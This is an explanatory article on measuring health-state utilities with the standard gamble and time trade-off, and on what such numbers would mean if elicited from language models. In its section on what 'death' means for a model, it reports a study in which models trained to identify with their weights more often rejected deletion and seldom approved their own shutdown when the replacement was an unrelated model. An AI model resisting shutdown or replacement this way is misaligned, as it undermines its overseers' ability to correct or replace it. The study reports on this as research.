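# Measuring how language models value health states with the standard gamble and time trade-off

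## What is a health-state utility, and whose would a language model's be?

A health-state utility is a number for how good a state of health is. Health economists use utilities to compare very different harms, such as a painful hip and severe depression, on one scale, and public bodies use them when deciding which treatments to pay for. Researchers calculate utilities by asking people what risk of death they would accept, or how many years of life they would give up, to be rid of a condition. Anyone can put the same questions to a language model and calculate a number from its replies, but it is much less clear what that number would describe.

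### The scale and the quality-adjusted life year

A health state is a description of someone's health that leaves out the cause, such as "severe pain, some problems walking". Its utility is the same whether it results from arthritis or a road accident. Full health has a utility of 1 and being dead has a utility of 0, so a state at 0.5 is halfway between them. Some states fall below 0 because people would rather be dead than live in them. Disutility is one minus the utility, and it measures the size of the harm relative to full health. It is 0.3 for a state at 0.7 and 1.2 for a state at −0.2.

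Economists multiply the utility of a health state by the years spent in it to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Suppose a patient has ten years to live in a state with a utility of 0.6, for a total of 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs. One drug raises the utility to 0.8 without lengthening life, which brings the total to 8, a gain of 2. Another drug leaves the utility unchanged but adds three years, which brings the total to 13 × 0.6 = 7.8, a gain of 1.8. If the utility of the untreated state were 0.7, the first drug would gain only 1 QALY and the second 2.1, so a change of 0.1 in one utility reverses the ranking.

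England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) divides the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra QALYs it brings, and uses the result to judge whether the treatment offers value for money (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026).

### The EQ-5D-5L and the 2026 UK value set

To value health states, researchers need a standard way to describe them. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire covers five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels: no problems (1), slight problems (2), moderate problems (3), severe problems (4), and extreme problems or being unable to do the activity (5). Each state's name is its five levels in that order, so 11111 is full health, 55555 is the worst state, and 21211 means slight problems with walking and usual activities and no problems elsewhere. There are 5⁵ = 3,125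 possible states.

No interviewer could ask about every health state, so researchers building a national value set have people value a selection and then estimate the rest. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults between January and September 2023, nearly all by video call. Each participant valued ten states by the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a state. The study plan, *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023), spread 102 states across the sample. Participants practised first, beginning with life in a wheelchair. At the end they saw the ranking their answers implied and could mark any answers they would now reconsider, which the researchers then excluded.

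A statistical model then turns the answers into a scoring table. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), an announcement from the professional society for health economics, describes the table as a decrement, an amount to subtract, for each level of each dimension below full health:

utility = 1 − (mobility + self-care + usual activities + pain + anxiety decrements)

If slight problems with walking lowered utility by 0.05 and slight problems with usual activities lowered it by 0.06 (both figures are invented), state 21211 would be worth 0.89. Adding decrements this way assumes that severe pain lowers utility by the same amount whether or not a person can walk. Rowen and colleagues defended this simplification in the protocol because they knew of no evidence in existing data that called for interactions between particular levels of different dimensions, and because estimating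 every possible interaction would have required an unmanageable number of states. But they planned to test one coarser term, for people with severe or extreme problems on more than one dimension.

The worst state, 55555, has a utility of −0.567, so ten years in it would count as −5.67 QALYs, far worse than immediate death. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reports a mean of 0.322 and a median of 0.336 across all 3,125 states. *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, by Mumford, Candlish and colleagues, checked all 12,500 ways of making a state one level worse on one dimension and found none that raised the utility. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the value set, as Lamb (2026) reported in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

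This value set is the natural human benchmark for a language model's answers because it is recent, uses a representative sample, and gives a value for every state. But it averages one country's answers to one kind of question. The previous UK set, based on interviews from the early 1990s and a three-level version of the questionnaire, gave its worst state nearly the same value, −0.594. Yet when Biz and colleagues converted the utilities behind 39 past NICE decisions from the old set to the new, almost all the utilities rose. The QALYs gained from cancer drugs rose by 12.5% on average, while those gained from non-cancer drugs that improve life without extending it fell by 37.5%.

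People also differ considerably in how they value health states. In *A new method for valuing health*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018) report a pilot with 76 members of the English public, almost a quarter of whom considered no EQ-5D state worse than being dead. They also argue that respondents construct a value for each state as they answer, rather than arriving with a settled one. If that is right, the UK table averages values that people constructed while answering, and we should hesitate to call a model's numbers wrong because they differ from it.

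### Expected utility

Some ways of measuring utility use gambles, and for those a rule must connect the worth of a gamble to the worth of its outcomes. Expected utility theory supplies one. A gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here each p is the probability of an outcome and each u is its utility. An operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If someone finds that operation as good as staying in their present state, then the present state also has a utility of 0.8 for them. The standard gamble, which asks people to weigh a state against a risk of death, relies on this inference. The theory assumes that people choose consistently and take probabilities at face value. The standard gamble still gives a number for a respondent who doesn't, but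 that number may not be their utility.

### What a language model is, and why its answers vary

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a passage. Its developers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. It writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it computes a score for every possible next token. The software converts these scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the most likely token. If the probability of answering "A" is 0.7, about 70 of 100 identical requests will return "A". Researchers with access to the scores can use them directly instead of sampling answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does this, reading the scores for a one-token choice from a single run of the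 model.

A model's answers can vary little when the same question is repeated. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) put 50 clinical dilemmas to twelve models, ten times each. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The 25 physicians who faced the same dilemmas disagreed far more. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians. The spread of 1,200 answers from one model therefore reflects how evenly balanced the options are in that model's scores, and cannot show how much the public disagrees, as interviews with 1,200 people could.

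### Three readings of one answer

Suppose a model must choose between ten years in state 31141 (severe pain and some problems walking) and seven years in full health, with death following either. It picks the seven years. That answer could be any of three things, and a researcher can prompt for each one more or less directly.

The utility may express the model's own preference. The prompt would be: "You can live ten years with severe pain and some problems walking, or seven years in full health. Which would you choose for yourself?" This wording is the closest to the one that produced the UK value set, whose participants also considered their own health. Some evidence suggests that models might have preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they picked, and found stable dispositions to choose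 certain kinds. However, these were tasks a language model can do, such as explaining a concept, rather than health states it would have to undergo.

The same answer may instead be a prediction about people, as when a model is asked, "Which would most people choose, ten years with severe pain and some problems walking or seven years in full health?" Survey data can show whether the prediction is right. A model could predict well without caring about pain, and it might even be repeating published value sets from its training text.

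The answer may instead be a judgement about what is best for someone else, as when a model is asked, "This patient can have ten years with severe pain and some problems walking, or seven years in full health. Which should this patient have?" Chandak and colleagues asked for something similar when they told each model to advise a patient as an experienced physician would. Advice involves considerations that a choice for oneself does not, above all the patient's wishes, which may differ from the adviser's and from the majority's.

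Human answers also shift with the question. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), points out that value sets come from people thinking about their own health, while studies of priorities ask how the health system should spend its money. When asked about spending on end-of-life care, many people would put quality of life ahead of extra time, which fits poorly with a new value set that tends to favour life-extending treatments. With people, the researcher at least knows whose view each answer expresses. Even when a model is asked to answer "for yourself", its reply may be a prediction of what a person would say, or of what a helpful assistant ought to say, because its training taught it to produce likely text.

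### Why "for yourself" is hard to interpret

Health states are hard to apply to a language model because they describe things like walking, washing, dressing and pain, which all presuppose a body. Devlin and colleagues note that human respondents must also imagine conditions they have probably never had. But people can draw on experiences such as a bad back or a week in bed, while a language model has only descriptions of them. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) gave models a game in which some ways of scoring points carried a penalty of pain, stated in words. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, mostly went for points until the stated pain passed a certain intensity, and then mostly avoided the pain. These choices resemble a trade-off, but Keeling and colleagues left open whether pain has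 any motivating force for a model beyond the word's place in the prompt.

The time trade-off is also hard to apply to a language model. A person who gives up three of their ten remaining years loses part of their life. A conversation with a model may last a few minutes, and the file that stores the model does not age, so it is unclear what years the model would be giving up.

Death poses the hardest problem because it sets the zero of the scale. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) lists five things that a model's "I" could refer to: its weights (the file of numbers that training produced), the current running process, the family of related models, the goal it pursues, or its preferences. Each ends under different conditions. Stopping the process ends it, even if someone keeps the transcript, but the weights survive until every copy is gone.

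Hao and Ho trained five models to describe themselves in each of these ways, using plain statements with no preferences or value judgements. After learning to identify with their weights, models rejected a plan to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. These models approved their own shutdown and deletion in 74% of answers when an identical copy would carry on elsewhere, but in only 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model. "Immediate death" could therefore be a total loss to a model or hardly a loss at all, depending on a self-description that a modest amount of training can change. Because immediate death is the zero point of the utility scale, such a change would alter every utility measured from it.

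Philosophers have not agreed on a candidate either. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers the hardware, the model as it runs on a single conversation, and the thread that links successive models within one conversation, and favours the second. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) argues that no one has to choose, and that users and models may switch between senses of "I" depending on the context.

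Chatbots speak as a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can make the same model speak as someone else. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured which tasks a model chose under several such personas. The choices of an "evil" persona had a weak negative correlation (−0.146) with those of the default assistant. A utility obtained from the assistant might therefore belong only to that persona, and another persona in the same model could give a different one.

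An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by telling the model to imagine that it is a 40-year-old person with a body and a normal lifespan. Pain, years and death then have their ordinary meanings. But "yourself" now refers to an invented person, and the model's answer looks much like a prediction of what that person would choose.

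## How do the standard gamble and time trade-off turn choices into numbers?

In both protocols, the respondent chooses between living in a health state and an alternative, which the interviewer adjusts until the respondent finds the two equally good. The interviewer adjusts the risk of death in the standard gamble and the number of healthy years in the time trade-off. Interviewers can use either method to value state 31141, which is severe pain with some problems walking.

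### The standard gamble

The respondent chooses between the certainty of ten years in state 31141, followed by death, and a gamble with a probability p of ten years in full health and a probability 1 − p of dying almost at once. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025) used this form to value life with seizures from a brain tumour, and described the bad outcome as a painless death within a week.

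The interviewer changes only p. At p = 1 the gamble is a guaranteed cure, and at p = 0 it is certain death, so for any state better than death the indifference point lies in between. De Boer, Stalmeier and colleagues (2002) looked for this point with 48 patients who had had surgery for oesophageal cancer, in *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*. They showed the odds on a board, offering a 100% chance of perfect health, then 0%, then 95%, and kept alternating between high and low offers until the patient called the options equal. Health economists call this "ping-pong". If the offers move by five points at a time, someone with an indifference point of 0.85 takes the gamble at 95%, refuses it at 5%, takes it at 90%, refuses it at 10%, and stops at 85%. The interviewer records 0.85 as the utility.

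Patients in De Boer and colleagues' study valued their own current health at 0.97 on average and an inoperable tumour at 0.34. This means the average patient would accept a 3% chance of death to be rid of their current health problems and a 66% chance to be rid of the tumour.

Interviewers can also start with a high chance of full health and lower it a step at a time, which *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire in patients* calls top-down titration. Robinson and colleagues, who ran their survey online without an interviewer, put all the offers in one table of eleven rows, with the risk of death going from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Respondents marked which option they preferred in each row, and the software blocked them from switching back and forth between the options. The table is quicker than ping-pong, but its large steps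 make the measurement coarse.

### The time trade-off

In the time trade-off, the respondent compares ten years in state 31141 with a shorter life in full health, and both end in death. In *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013) showed participants each life as a coloured bar on a screen, asked them to imagine "someone like you" facing the choice, and then asked which life they would choose.

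*Time to tweak the TTO* sets out a typical order of offers. The interviewer starts with ten healthy years, which everyone should prefer to ten years in pain, so a respondent who picks the pain has probably misunderstood the task. The second offer is zero healthy years, which means immediate death. A respondent who still prefers the ten years in pain considers the state better than dead. The interviewer then offers five healthy years and moves up or down by a year or six months at a time. Suppose our respondent prefers the ten years in pain to five or six healthy years, but cannot choose between the ten years in pain and seven healthy years. The interviewer records seven years, and the utility is 7/10 = 0.70.

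Some questionnaires ask how many years the respondent would give up. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* asked this and divided the answer by ten, which gives the disutility directly, so giving up three years out of ten is a disutility of 0.3.

Bisection is a faster search, in which each offer falls halfway between the longest healthy life the respondent has refused and the shortest they have accepted. Our respondent refuses 5 years, accepts 7.5 and refuses 6.25, so the indifference point lies between 6.25 and 7.5. Every answer halves the range, so five answers narrow ten years to less than four months. The same search works for the probabilities in a standard gamble. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, point out that bisection always takes the same number of questions, but the number in top-down titration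 depends on the answers, so respondents who notice this may choose answers that let them finish sooner. They also report that the order of the offers affects the result, with titration giving utilities 0.10 to 0.15 higher than ping-pong.

Either way, a series of choices only establishes a range. If someone prefers the ten years in pain to 6.5 healthy years, but prefers 7 healthy years to the ten in pain, their utility lies between 0.65 and 0.70, and recording a single figure implies more precision than their choices support. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare*, argue for treating the answers behind the new UK value set as intervals for this reason. Respondents also seem unsure of the exact point. Of the 121 people Janssen and colleagues interviewed, 95% found the task easy to understand, but 60% found it difficult to decide where the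 two lives were about the same.

### Deriving the two formulas

The step from an indifference point to a utility needs a theory of what a stretch of life is worth. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard…*, starts both derivations from the same equation:

U(Q,T) = H(Q)G(T)

U(Q,T) is the value of living T years in health state Q. H(Q) is the value of the state itself, the health-state utility we want to measure, and G(T) is the value of a life lasting T years. We set H = 1 for full health and U = 0 for death. We can choose these two numbers freely, much as Celsius chose the numbers for the freezing and boiling points of water.

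In the standard gamble, our respondent finds ten years in the state exactly as good as the gamble, so by expected utility theory:

H(Q)G(10) = p × G(10) + (1 − p) × 0

Dividing both sides by G(10) gives H(Q) = p. G(10), the value of ten years of life, cancels because the state and the cure last equally long, so the result doesn't depend on whether the respondent cares more about the early years than the late ones. The derivation does assume that the respondent weighs probabilities as the theory requires.

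In the time trade-off, T₁ years in the state are as good as T₂ years in full health:

H(Q)G(T₁) = G(T₂), so H(Q) = G(T₂)/G(T₁)

The time trade-off involves no probabilities, so it does not rely on expected utility. Unlike in the standard gamble, G does not cancel out, because the two lives have different lengths. The usual formula, H(Q) = T₂/T₁, follows only if G(T) = T, meaning that every year counts equally. If our respondent valued the first seven years of a ten-year life at 80% of the whole, the true utility of state 31141 would be 0.80, but the formula would still give 0.70.

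The same person has valued the same state at 0.70 by the time trade-off and 0.85 by the standard gamble. Both numbers are supposed to be H(31141), so at least one is wrong. The disutility is 0.30 by the time trade-off, twice the 0.15 by the standard gamble. Curing the condition for ten years would therefore gain 3 QALYs by the first method and 1.5 by the second, and a drug that did so at a given price would look twice as cost-effective by the first. Bleichrodt notes that real respondents commonly show a gap in this direction, which means that at least one of the assumptions regularly fails.

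### States worse than dead

The time trade-off as described so far cannot value a state like 55555 for someone who would rather die immediately than live in it, because an interviewer cannot offer less than zero years of healthy life.

Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead*, review the older solution. The respondent chooses between immediate death and a ten-year life that contains tᵢ years in full health and tⱼ years in the bad state. The interviewer lengthens the healthy part until the whole life is no better or worse than death. If every year counts equally, then:

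tᵢ + H(Q)tⱼ = 0, so H(Q) = −tᵢ/tⱼ

Someone who needs six healthy years to make up for four years in the state gives it a value of −6/4 = −1.5. The worse the state, the smaller tⱼ becomes, and dividing by a small number produces a very large negative value. The British study of the early 1990s let people trade in units of three months, so its lowest possible value came from nine years and nine months of health against three months in the state, or −9.75/0.25 = −39. Tilling and colleagues calculate that the minimum would have been −9 with whole years and −119 with single months. The lowest possible value therefore depended on the researchers' choice of time unit, and a few such extreme answers could dominate an average.

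Researchers dealt with this by rescaling the negative values to fit between −1 and 0. One formula that Attema and colleagues list, x/(1 − x), turns −39 into −0.975. After this rescaling, a change of 0.1 below zero no longer means the same as a change of 0.1 above zero. The old UK value set relied on rescaled values, so researchers calculated its value for the worst state differently from the new set's, even though the two values are close.

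The lead-time version of the time trade-off avoids the small denominator by adding ten healthy years to the start of the life with the health problems. The respondent now compares ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state with T healthy years alone, and can give up some of the added years to escape the state. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, derive the formula from the same kind of equation as before:

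G(T) = G(10) + H(Q)[G(20) − G(10)]

If every year counts equally, this becomes H(Q) = (T − 10)/10. A respondent who would accept as few as four healthy years to avoid the ten bad years gives the state a value of (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6. The derivation also assumes that ten bad years are equally bad whether or not ten good years came before them.

Janssen and colleagues report that when researchers used the lead-time question for every state, including mild ones, many respondents traded away all the time on offer even for states that were clearly not severe, and answers clustered at zero. They therefore tested a composite version that begins with the ordinary time trade-off and switches to the lead-time question only if the respondent gives up all ten healthy years. Average values ranged from 0.946 for state 21111 to −0.104 for state 53555. Answers for 53555 clustered at 0 and at −1, which the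 average doesn't show.

The composite version is now standard, and *EQ-5D population norms for England* confirms that the new UK value set is based on it. A respondent can give up no more than the ten added years, so the scale stops at −1 even for someone who considers a state far worse. Manski and Mullahy explain that the UK analysts treated such answers as cut off at −1 and estimated the values below it with a statistical model that assumes a bell-shaped distribution of utilities. They consider the estimates fragile if the real distribution has another shape. Lipman and colleagues raise a second problem, which is that positive values come from bad health that starts now, while negative values come from bad health that starts in ten years. If people care less about distant years, the positive and negative values are not quite comparable.

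The standard gamble can also give values below zero. Torrance, in a review for the *Journal of Health Economics*, describes both methods for states better and worse than death. For a state worse than death, death becomes the certain option, and the gamble offers full health with probability p or the bad state with probability 1 − p. At indifference, 0 = p + (1 − p)H(Q), so H(Q) = −p/(1 − p). Someone who needs a 37.5% chance of full health before risking the state gives it a value of −0.6. As p approaches 1, the value approaches minus infinity, as it did in the older time trade-off.

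### Does the share of life given up stay the same?

If ten years in state 31141 are as good as seven in full health, then twenty years in that state should be as good as fourteen in full health. Health economists call this constant proportional trade-off. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the conditions that justify multiplying a utility by a number of years. If it doesn't hold, a utility measured over ten years may not apply to a patient who will live for two years or forty.

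The test is to ask the same people about the same health state over different periods and compare the share of each period they give up. Attema and colleagues report that utilities often change with the length of the period and tend to fall as it gets longer, but that some studies find the opposite and no systematic effect emerges.

Someone could pass the test without valuing every year equally. Suppose the worth of a life grows as some power of its length, G(T) = Tʳ. Then H(Q) = (T₂/T₁)ʳ, so people still give up the same share over any period, but T₂/T₁ equals the utility only if r is 1. A failure is harder to interpret, because the share could change either because H(Q) changes with duration or because G has another shape. In *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, Attema and Brouwer (2010) separated these explanations by correcting each person's answers for how much that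 person valued different lengths of life. The corrected utilities were still higher for longer periods. This result counts against the equation both protocols start from, which assumes that H(Q) is the same for every T.

The equation also cannot represent the states Attema and colleagues describe, which people would tolerate for a limited time but no longer. The first years in such a state add value to a life and later years subtract it, but a single H(Q) cannot change sign partway through. The safest course is to report every utility with the duration used to measure it, which in most studies is ten or twenty years.

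### What the scale says about severity

Comparing harms means comparing disutilities. A mild harm with a utility of 0.95 has a disutility of 0.05, and a severe one with a utility of 0.40 has a disutility of 0.60. The severe harm is therefore 12 times as bad over the same period. If the mild harm's utility were 0.99, its disutility would be 0.01, and the severe harm would be 60 times as bad.

| Utility of the mild harm | Disutility | Ratio if the severe harm is at 0.40 | Ratio if the severe harm is at 0.45 |
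|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 12 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 60 | 55 |

An error of 0.05 in the severe harm hardly matters, but an error of 0.04 in the mild one multiplies the ratio by five, and the usual protocols are too coarse to rule that out. In *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off*, the smallest trade in a ten-year task is six months, or 0.05 of utility. A respondent who would give up five weeks to be rid of a mild problem has a utility of about 0.99, but must choose an answer that implies either 1 or 0.95. The standard gamble can be finer. The software in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* changed the risk of death in steps of one percentage point, while its time trade-off used steps of one year out of twenty, or 0.05.

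Janssen and colleagues found an average disutility of 1.104 for 53555 and 0.054 for 21111, which is slight problems with walking and nothing else. By these averages, 53555 is about 20 times as bad as 21111. But the 95% confidence interval for the mean value of 21111 runs from 0.921 to 0.972, and that uncertainty alone means the ratio could be anywhere from 14 to 39. The median answer for 21111 was 1, so at least half of the participants would give up no time to avoid it. The ratio can't be calculated for them because their disutility for 21111 is zero.

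Severity ratios avoid the difficulty of saying what death would be for a language model. *Drop Dead* (2020) argues that setting dead at zero was arbitrary, and that neither utility theory nor the calculation of QALY gains requires it. Moving the zero to another state would divide every disutility by the same number, so 0.60/0.05 would still be 12. A severity ratio needs full health at the top and some worse state that the respondent can weigh against it.

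Robinson and colleagues measured brief seizures partly in this way, because they thought it absurd to ask people to weigh one day of illness against immediate death. Their "chained" gamble replaces death with an anchor state, 45433, so that the respondent risks a day in that state for a chance of a day in full health. An ordinary standard gamble then gives the anchor's own utility, H(A), and the two combine:

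H(Q) = p + (1 − p)H(A)

The anchor had an average utility of 0.318. Someone who gave it that value and was indifferent at p = 0.9 would give the seizure a utility of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.318 = 0.932. Chaining also makes the measurement finer. A ten-point step in p changes the utility by 0.10 when death is the bad outcome, by about 0.07 with this anchor, and by only 0.02 with an anchor at 0.8. However, any error in the anchor's utility carries over to every state measured against it.

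### The person trade-off

In both protocols, the respondent considers one life at a time. To value harms to others, researchers can use the person trade-off, in which the respondent says how many people with one condition a health service would have to cure to do as much good as curing 100 people with another. If the answers matched the utilities above, curing 100 people of the severe harm (0.40) would do as much good as curing 1,200 of the mild one (0.95).

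The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much healthy life people worldwide lose to each disease. Its severity weights once came from person trade-offs made by a small group of health professionals. Turner and colleagues recount that critics attacked this approach, and that since the 2010 edition the researchers have instead asked members of the public which of two described people is healthier.

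People's answers to the time trade-off do not always predict how they trade off numbers of people. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005) asked 64 Americans both kinds of question in *Trading people versus trading time*. A participant who judged 40 years in full health as good as 50 years with paraplegia gave paraplegia a utility of 0.8. For that participant, saving 100 able-bodied people should be as good as saving 100/0.8 = 125 people with paraplegia, or preventing 100/0.2 = 500 cases of it. Among participants who compared saving able-bodied people with saving people with paraplegia, the median predicted from the time trade-off was 130 people with paraplegia. The actual median was 100, and 91% valued the two groups' lives equally. When participants compared saving lives with preventing paraplegia, or curing leg pain with curing breathlessness, their answers did not differ significantly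 from the predictions, although the answers varied enormously.

The participants thought aloud as they answered, and their reasons explain the difference. When they compared two groups whose lives were at risk, 68% mentioned considerations such as the equal worth of lives or the wish to avoid discrimination, compared with 5% when they traded years. One woman preferred less than a day in perfect health to fifty years with paraplegia, but still valued the lives of people with and without paraplegia equally.

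## Why do the two methods give people different values for the same state?

Our respondent valued state 31141 at 0.85 by the standard gamble and 0.70 by the time trade-off. Researchers have asked the same people both questions since the 1970s, and the standard gamble has usually given the higher utility.

The size of the gap varies across health states and studies. *A comparison of individual and collective decision making for standard gamble* (Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2020) asked 163 business students to value three states lasting 50 years. Standard gamble values were about 0.03 higher overall, about 0.06 higher for the most severe state (32322) and no higher for the mildest (11221). The gap was no smaller when students discussed the choices in pairs and answered together. *Do we agree on health state outcomes?* (Balázs and Brodszky, 2026) reviewed six comparisons, five of them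 with patients who valued their own condition. The standard gamble gave a higher average in four, by 0.01 to 0.06, the same average in one and a lower average in one. In a study of people with myopia, both methods gave a mean of 0.95, but one person's two values could easily differ by 0.2 in either direction.

The gap affects any comparison with the UK value set, which comes from the time trade-off. A language model that answered the standard gamble exactly as people do would probably still give values above the UK ones, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model rated health states higher than people do.

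### The older explanation

Economists long attributed the gap to how people value length of life. Many people care more about next year than about a year in the distant future. For them G(T), the value of living T years, is concave, so each extra year adds less than the one before. The three years our respondent gives up are the last of the ten, so they are worth less than 30% of the value of all ten. This makes the usual time trade-off formula give too low a utility, but it does not affect the standard gamble.

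A plausible amount of concavity explains only part of the difference in our example. If G(T) = T^0.8, seven years are worth 0.7^0.8 = 0.75 of ten, so the utility rises only from 0.70 to 0.75. Reaching 0.85 would take a power of about 0.46, which would make the first five years of a ten-year life worth 73% of the whole.

People also don't reliably value later years less. In *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004) estimated the power for each of 43 people from gambles on length of life. The median was 0.80, but the mean was 1.16, and a power above 1 means that later years count for more. Lipman and colleagues (2022) used a method without gambles in a study of 150 members of the Dutch public. They asked people to divide 20 years at a point where full health before it and back pain after it would be as good as back pain before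 it and full health after it. Someone who values every year equally would choose ten years. The average answer was 9.67, but 37% of people valued earlier years more and 49% valued later years more.

Bleichrodt's more basic objection was that the older explanation assumes expected utility theory. If the theory held, the standard gamble would always reflect people's preferences at least as well as the time trade-off, because only the time trade-off depends on the shape of G. But several studies had found that the standard gamble reflected preferences less well, so something must distort it too.

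### Probability weighting and loss aversion

Bleichrodt looked for the distortion using prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose between gambles. In this theory, people treat probabilities below about 0.35 as larger than they are and probabilities above it as smaller. Bleichrodt gives the example of someone who is indifferent at a 70% chance of full health but weighs that chance as if it were 55%. The standard gamble would give the state a utility of 0.70, although the person's utility for it is 0.55. Most indifference points are well above 0.35, so probability weighting usually makes standard gamble utilities too high. It cannot affect the time trade-off, which involves no probabilities.

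People also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they give losses more weight. Both protocols hold the life in poor health fixed, so Bleichrodt supposes that respondents take that life as their reference point. In the time trade-off, they gain health but lose years. In the standard gamble, they might gain health or die. Loss-averse respondents want more in return for a loss, so they ask for more healthy years in the time trade-off and a better chance of a cure in the standard gamble, which makes both utilities too high.

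| Influence | Effect on standard gamble utility | Effect on time trade-off utility |
|---|---|---|
| Later years count for less | None | Too low |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | None |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |

Scale compatibility, the extra weight people give to whatever is measured in the units of their answer, also raises time trade-off utilities, but its effect on the standard gamble has no clear direction. On this account, the errors in the standard gamble mostly add up, while those in the time trade-off partly cancel. Bleichrodt therefore warned that correcting the time trade-off for curvature alone removes the one error that offsets the others, and may leave the result further from people's preferences.

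### Correcting the formulas

If we know how loss averse a respondent is, we can work back from the answer to the utility. Start with the standard gamble and measure everything from the life in poor health, which has utility H. A cure adds 1 − H and has probability p. Death takes away H and has probability 1 − p, and the respondent multiplies that loss by λ. At the indifference point the two balance:

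p(1 − H) = λ(1 − p)H, so H = p/(p + λ(1 − p))

In the time trade-off, the respondent gives up T₁ − T₂ years, each worth H, and this loss again counts λ times. In return, each of the remaining T₂ years improves by 1 − H:

T₂(1 − H) = λ(T₁ − T₂)H, so H = T₂/(T₂ + λ(T₁ − T₂))

With λ = 1, both formulas reduce to the usual ones. With λ = 2, our respondent's 0.85 becomes 0.85/(0.85 + 0.30) = 0.74, and 0.70 becomes 7/(7 + 6) = 0.54. Correcting for loss aversion alone therefore widens the gap between them from 0.15 to 0.20.

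Probability weighting needs a curve. Tversky and Kahneman proposed this one in 1992:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, using choices about money. With these values, an 85% chance of a cure gets a weight of 0.65 and a 15% chance of death gets 0.22. If losses count double, the corrected standard gamble utility is 0.65/(0.65 + 2 × 0.22), or about 0.60. For the time trade-off, the concave G(T) = T^0.8 from before makes seven years worth 0.75 of ten, so the corrected utility is 0.75/(0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.60. These parameters are illustrative, and other reasonable choices would not make the two results match so closely.

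| Correction | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Loss aversion only (λ = 2) | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Probability weighting or curvature only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Correcting for probability weighting and curvature brings both values to 0.75. Correcting for loss aversion then lowers them together, and with λ = 4 both would be 0.43. Agreement between the corrected values is therefore no evidence that the researchers have the right λ, even though λ greatly affects the utility.

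The correction also changes how much worse one state is than another. Without it, a state valued at 0.40 is 12 times as bad as one valued at 0.95. With λ = 2, the disutilities become 0.75 and 0.095, and the ratio falls to about 8.

### Measuring the distortions in each person

In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) were the first to measure all three influences in each respondent and correct both methods for all three together. They recruited 99 business students in Rotterdam and dropped two who refused to give up any years of life. The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and valued health states 21211, 31221 and 32341 with both methods.

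The students then chose between medicines that might lengthen or shorten a healthy life ending at 70. Three linked questions gave each student's λ. In their 2022 paper, Lipman and colleagues gave the example of someone who is indifferent between no change and a 50–50 gamble on gaining five years or losing three. This person also finds a 50% chance of gaining five years as good as gaining two for certain, and a 50% chance of losing three years as bad as losing one for certain. Since the gamble's gain and loss balance, gaining two years must balance losing one, so λ = 2/1 = 2. Probability weighting does not affect λ because each question uses the same 50% chance.

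Further questions built up a series of gains and a series of losses in steps that the student found equally important, which showed the curvature. Finally, the students said what guaranteed change in lifespan was as good to them as each gamble, with chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The researchers already knew how much each student valued those years, so they could work out how heavily the student weighed each chance.

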